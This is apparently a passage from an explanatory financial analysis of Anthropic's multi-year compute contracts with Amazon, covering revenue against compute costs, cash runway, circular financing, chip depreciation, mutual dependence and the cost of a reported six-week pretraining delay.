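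Committing to capacity in advance has helped Anthropic so far. In the first half of 2025 its compute and infrastructure cost about twice its revenue, according to Zinner. A year later they cost 55% of revenue, because revenue had grown much faster than the bills. But if revenue fell 20% from its third-quarter level and the compute bill stayed the same, that bill's share of revenue would rise from 58% to 73%.

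The table uses figures from Rijo, AdValorem and Sean. The compute cost for the second quarter follows from the growth rate Sean gives.

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | About $5.6 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Share of revenue left after compute | 52% | 42% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | About $2.10 | About $1.70 |
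| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Anthropic can comfortably pay its bills for the next year. Four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter level would bring in $67.8 billion, almost all of the $69.8 billion due to suppliers in the 12 months from 30 September. Anthropic also has $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. It has used up little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

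Anthropic's ability to meet its commitments in later years depends on growth. It expects to incur nearly half of its $895.4 billion in commitments before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem. After the first year's $69.8 billion, that leaves about $375 billion over three and a quarter years, or about $115 billion a year. Based on the third-quarter results, its other costs, excluding non-cash donation charges, appear to be at most $23 billion a year.

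If revenue stopped growing now and the other costs stayed the same, Anthropic would use about $25 billion of its cash in the first year and $70 billion a year after that. The money would run out around spring 2029. The share offering it described in November would raise about $59 billion at the middle of the price range, enough for another ten months. Anthropic would need about $138 billion in revenue a year to pay these bills from revenue alone, roughly twice its third-quarter rate.

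That is a harsh test for a company whose revenue grew 47% in a single quarter, since two more quarters like that would more than double it. Anthropic could also drop some of its other commitments in a downturn. It couldn't drop the Amazon minimum, but at $11 billion a year that is only 16% of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic could easily pay that if it were the only contract, so the danger comes from the combined size of all its contracts.

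Anthropic is trying to narrow the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum spending. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a sixth of what it owes suppliers over the 12 months from September.

### Does the money move in a circle?

Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. Some of AWS's revenue may therefore come from Amazon's own money.

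Suppose Amazon buys one dollar of Anthropic stock and Anthropic spends that dollar on Trainium. AWS records a dollar of revenue. At its average margin, supplying the computing costs AWS about 61 cents, including electricity, staff, and wear on the chips and buildings. Amazon has its dollar back and owns a dollar of stock, so in effect it has bought the stock by supplying computing that cost it 61 cents. It also reports 39 cents of operating profit, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

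Most of the money Anthropic pays Amazon probably comes from outside Amazon. When a business pays Anthropic for Claude and Anthropic uses the money to rent chips, AWS's revenue comes from that business. The same is true if the business buys Claude through Bedrock, in which case Amazon keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, which may pay some of it back for computing.

Amazon's investments since April, including the money still to come, total at most $25 billion. Even if Anthropic spent all of it at AWS, it would cover only 23% of the minimum. In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its compute bill from all suppliers by $7.1 billion.

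Suppliers in many industries finance their customers, as carmakers do when they lend people money to buy cars. This is fine if the customer could pay anyway and has a real use for the product. It would be a problem if Anthropic could pay AWS only with money from Amazon, if it rented chips that stood idle, or if it had agreed to pay more than the market price in return for the investment. In the third case, part of AWS's revenue would be Amazon's own money coming back. Strong demand for Claude makes the first two cases unlikely today, but outsiders can't rule out the third because the contract price is secret.

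Linking the financing to capacity offers some protection. Cape Fear Advisors write in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that the financing becomes available when Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute, while Zinner writes that Anthropic meets them. If Cape Fear Advisors are right, Amazon has to supply working hardware first, so the financing can't support sales that exist only on paper. The facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's shares begin trading.

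Supplying Anthropic with more computing also raises Amazon's reported profits, because it helps Anthropic grow, which raises Anthropic's valuation, and Amazon records a gain on its stake. Amazon booked $16.8 billion of such gains before tax in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). These gains bring in no cash and can reverse. Amazon reports them separately from AWS's operating income, so investors can leave them out when they judge the cloud business.

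Amazon discloses more to investors about its relationship with Anthropic than some of Anthropic's other suppliers do about theirs. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon names Anthropic in its quarterly report, while Alphabet and Microsoft did not name it in any of their 2026 filings. Anthropic's prospectus omits Amazon from its related-party sections because those cover holders of voting shares, and Amazon's shares have no vote.

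### Is ten years too long for this hardware?

Trainium3 chips are expected to last five to six years, so one installed in December 2026 would reach the end of its expected life by the end of 2032, more than three years before the contract ends.

Anthropic has the option to buy later generations of the chips, so it can move its spending from the 2026 chips to newer ones as Trainium improves. Amazon owns the hardware and has to replace it.

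The option doesn't settle who pays when older chips lose value, and the companies haven't published the terms that would. If the cost of a given amount of computing halved every two years (an invented rate), work that costs a dollar in 2027 would cost 25 cents in 2031. If Anthropic had to keep renting its 2027 chips at the original price, it would then be paying four times the going rate. If it could return them early, Amazon would have to find someone else to rent them, at a much lower price.

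Falling costs also make a minimum set in dollars harder to meet. At the same hypothetical rate, Anthropic would have to use four times as much computing in 2031 to spend the same $11 billion. So far its total capacity has grown much faster than that, reportedly more than tripling in a single year.

The option also doesn't help Anthropic if Trainium falls behind its competitors, because Anthropic would still owe Amazon the minimum. But the minimum is small compared with Anthropic's total need for computing, so as long as Anthropic keeps growing, it can direct most of its new spending to whichever chip is best.

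### How much does each depend on the other?

Anthropic's minimum commitment is about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog, by Sean's calculation. But its yearly average is only about 1.5% of Amazon's revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and about 6% of AWS's current revenue. If AWS grows by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy expects, that average will be about 3% of AWS's revenue by the end of 2028.

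Amazon has far more at stake as an investor. It valued its Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion on 30 September, more than twice the contract minimum. The holding consisted of $146.2 billion of convertible notes and $92.5 billion of non-voting preferred stock. A 10% fall in its value would give Amazon a paper loss of about $24 billion, equal to more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments.

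The value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic is uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Amazon values the notes at about $79.44 per Anthropic share but the preferred stock at about $56.40. The prices differ because Amazon updates the value of the notes every quarter but adjusts the preferred stock only when a new price appears. Amazon's whole holding would be worth about $196 billion at the lower price and about $277 billion at the higher one. Anthropic, which owes the notes, values them at $130.5 billion, $15.7 billion less than Amazon does.

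Amazon's stake gives it a strong reason to keep Anthropic supplied, because a chip shortage that slowed Anthropic's growth would also reduce the stake's value. But the stake doesn't guarantee Anthropic priority. AWS also serves competing AI companies, and Millward reports that Jassy expects six to eight models to be able to handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years. That would benefit Amazon through Bedrock, which sells many models, but stronger competition could hurt its investment in Anthropic by pushing down Claude's prices.

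Anthropic depends on Amazon for its daily operations more than Amazon depends on Anthropic. Trainium probably supplies about two-fifths of Anthropic's computing power, and Anthropic's other suppliers couldn't replace that quickly in a shortage. Amazon could find other customers for the chips more easily than Anthropic could find other chips.

If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic would have more capacity than it needed and might struggle to pay for it. Amazon could lose revenue and have trouble renting out the spare chips, and its stake in Anthropic could fall in value at the same time. Amazon would probably survive these losses because it has other businesses. Anthropic has no comparable business to fall back on, although its cash would give it time to cut costs and renegotiate.

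### Would fixed payments make it harder to slow down?

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Amodei wrote that the main purpose of the delay was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

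Judging from the contract terms, fixed payments probably make a long slowdown more expensive for Anthropic, because it would owe Amazon the same minimum while revenue from new models arrived later. A six-week delay should cost much less, because Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments in the meantime.
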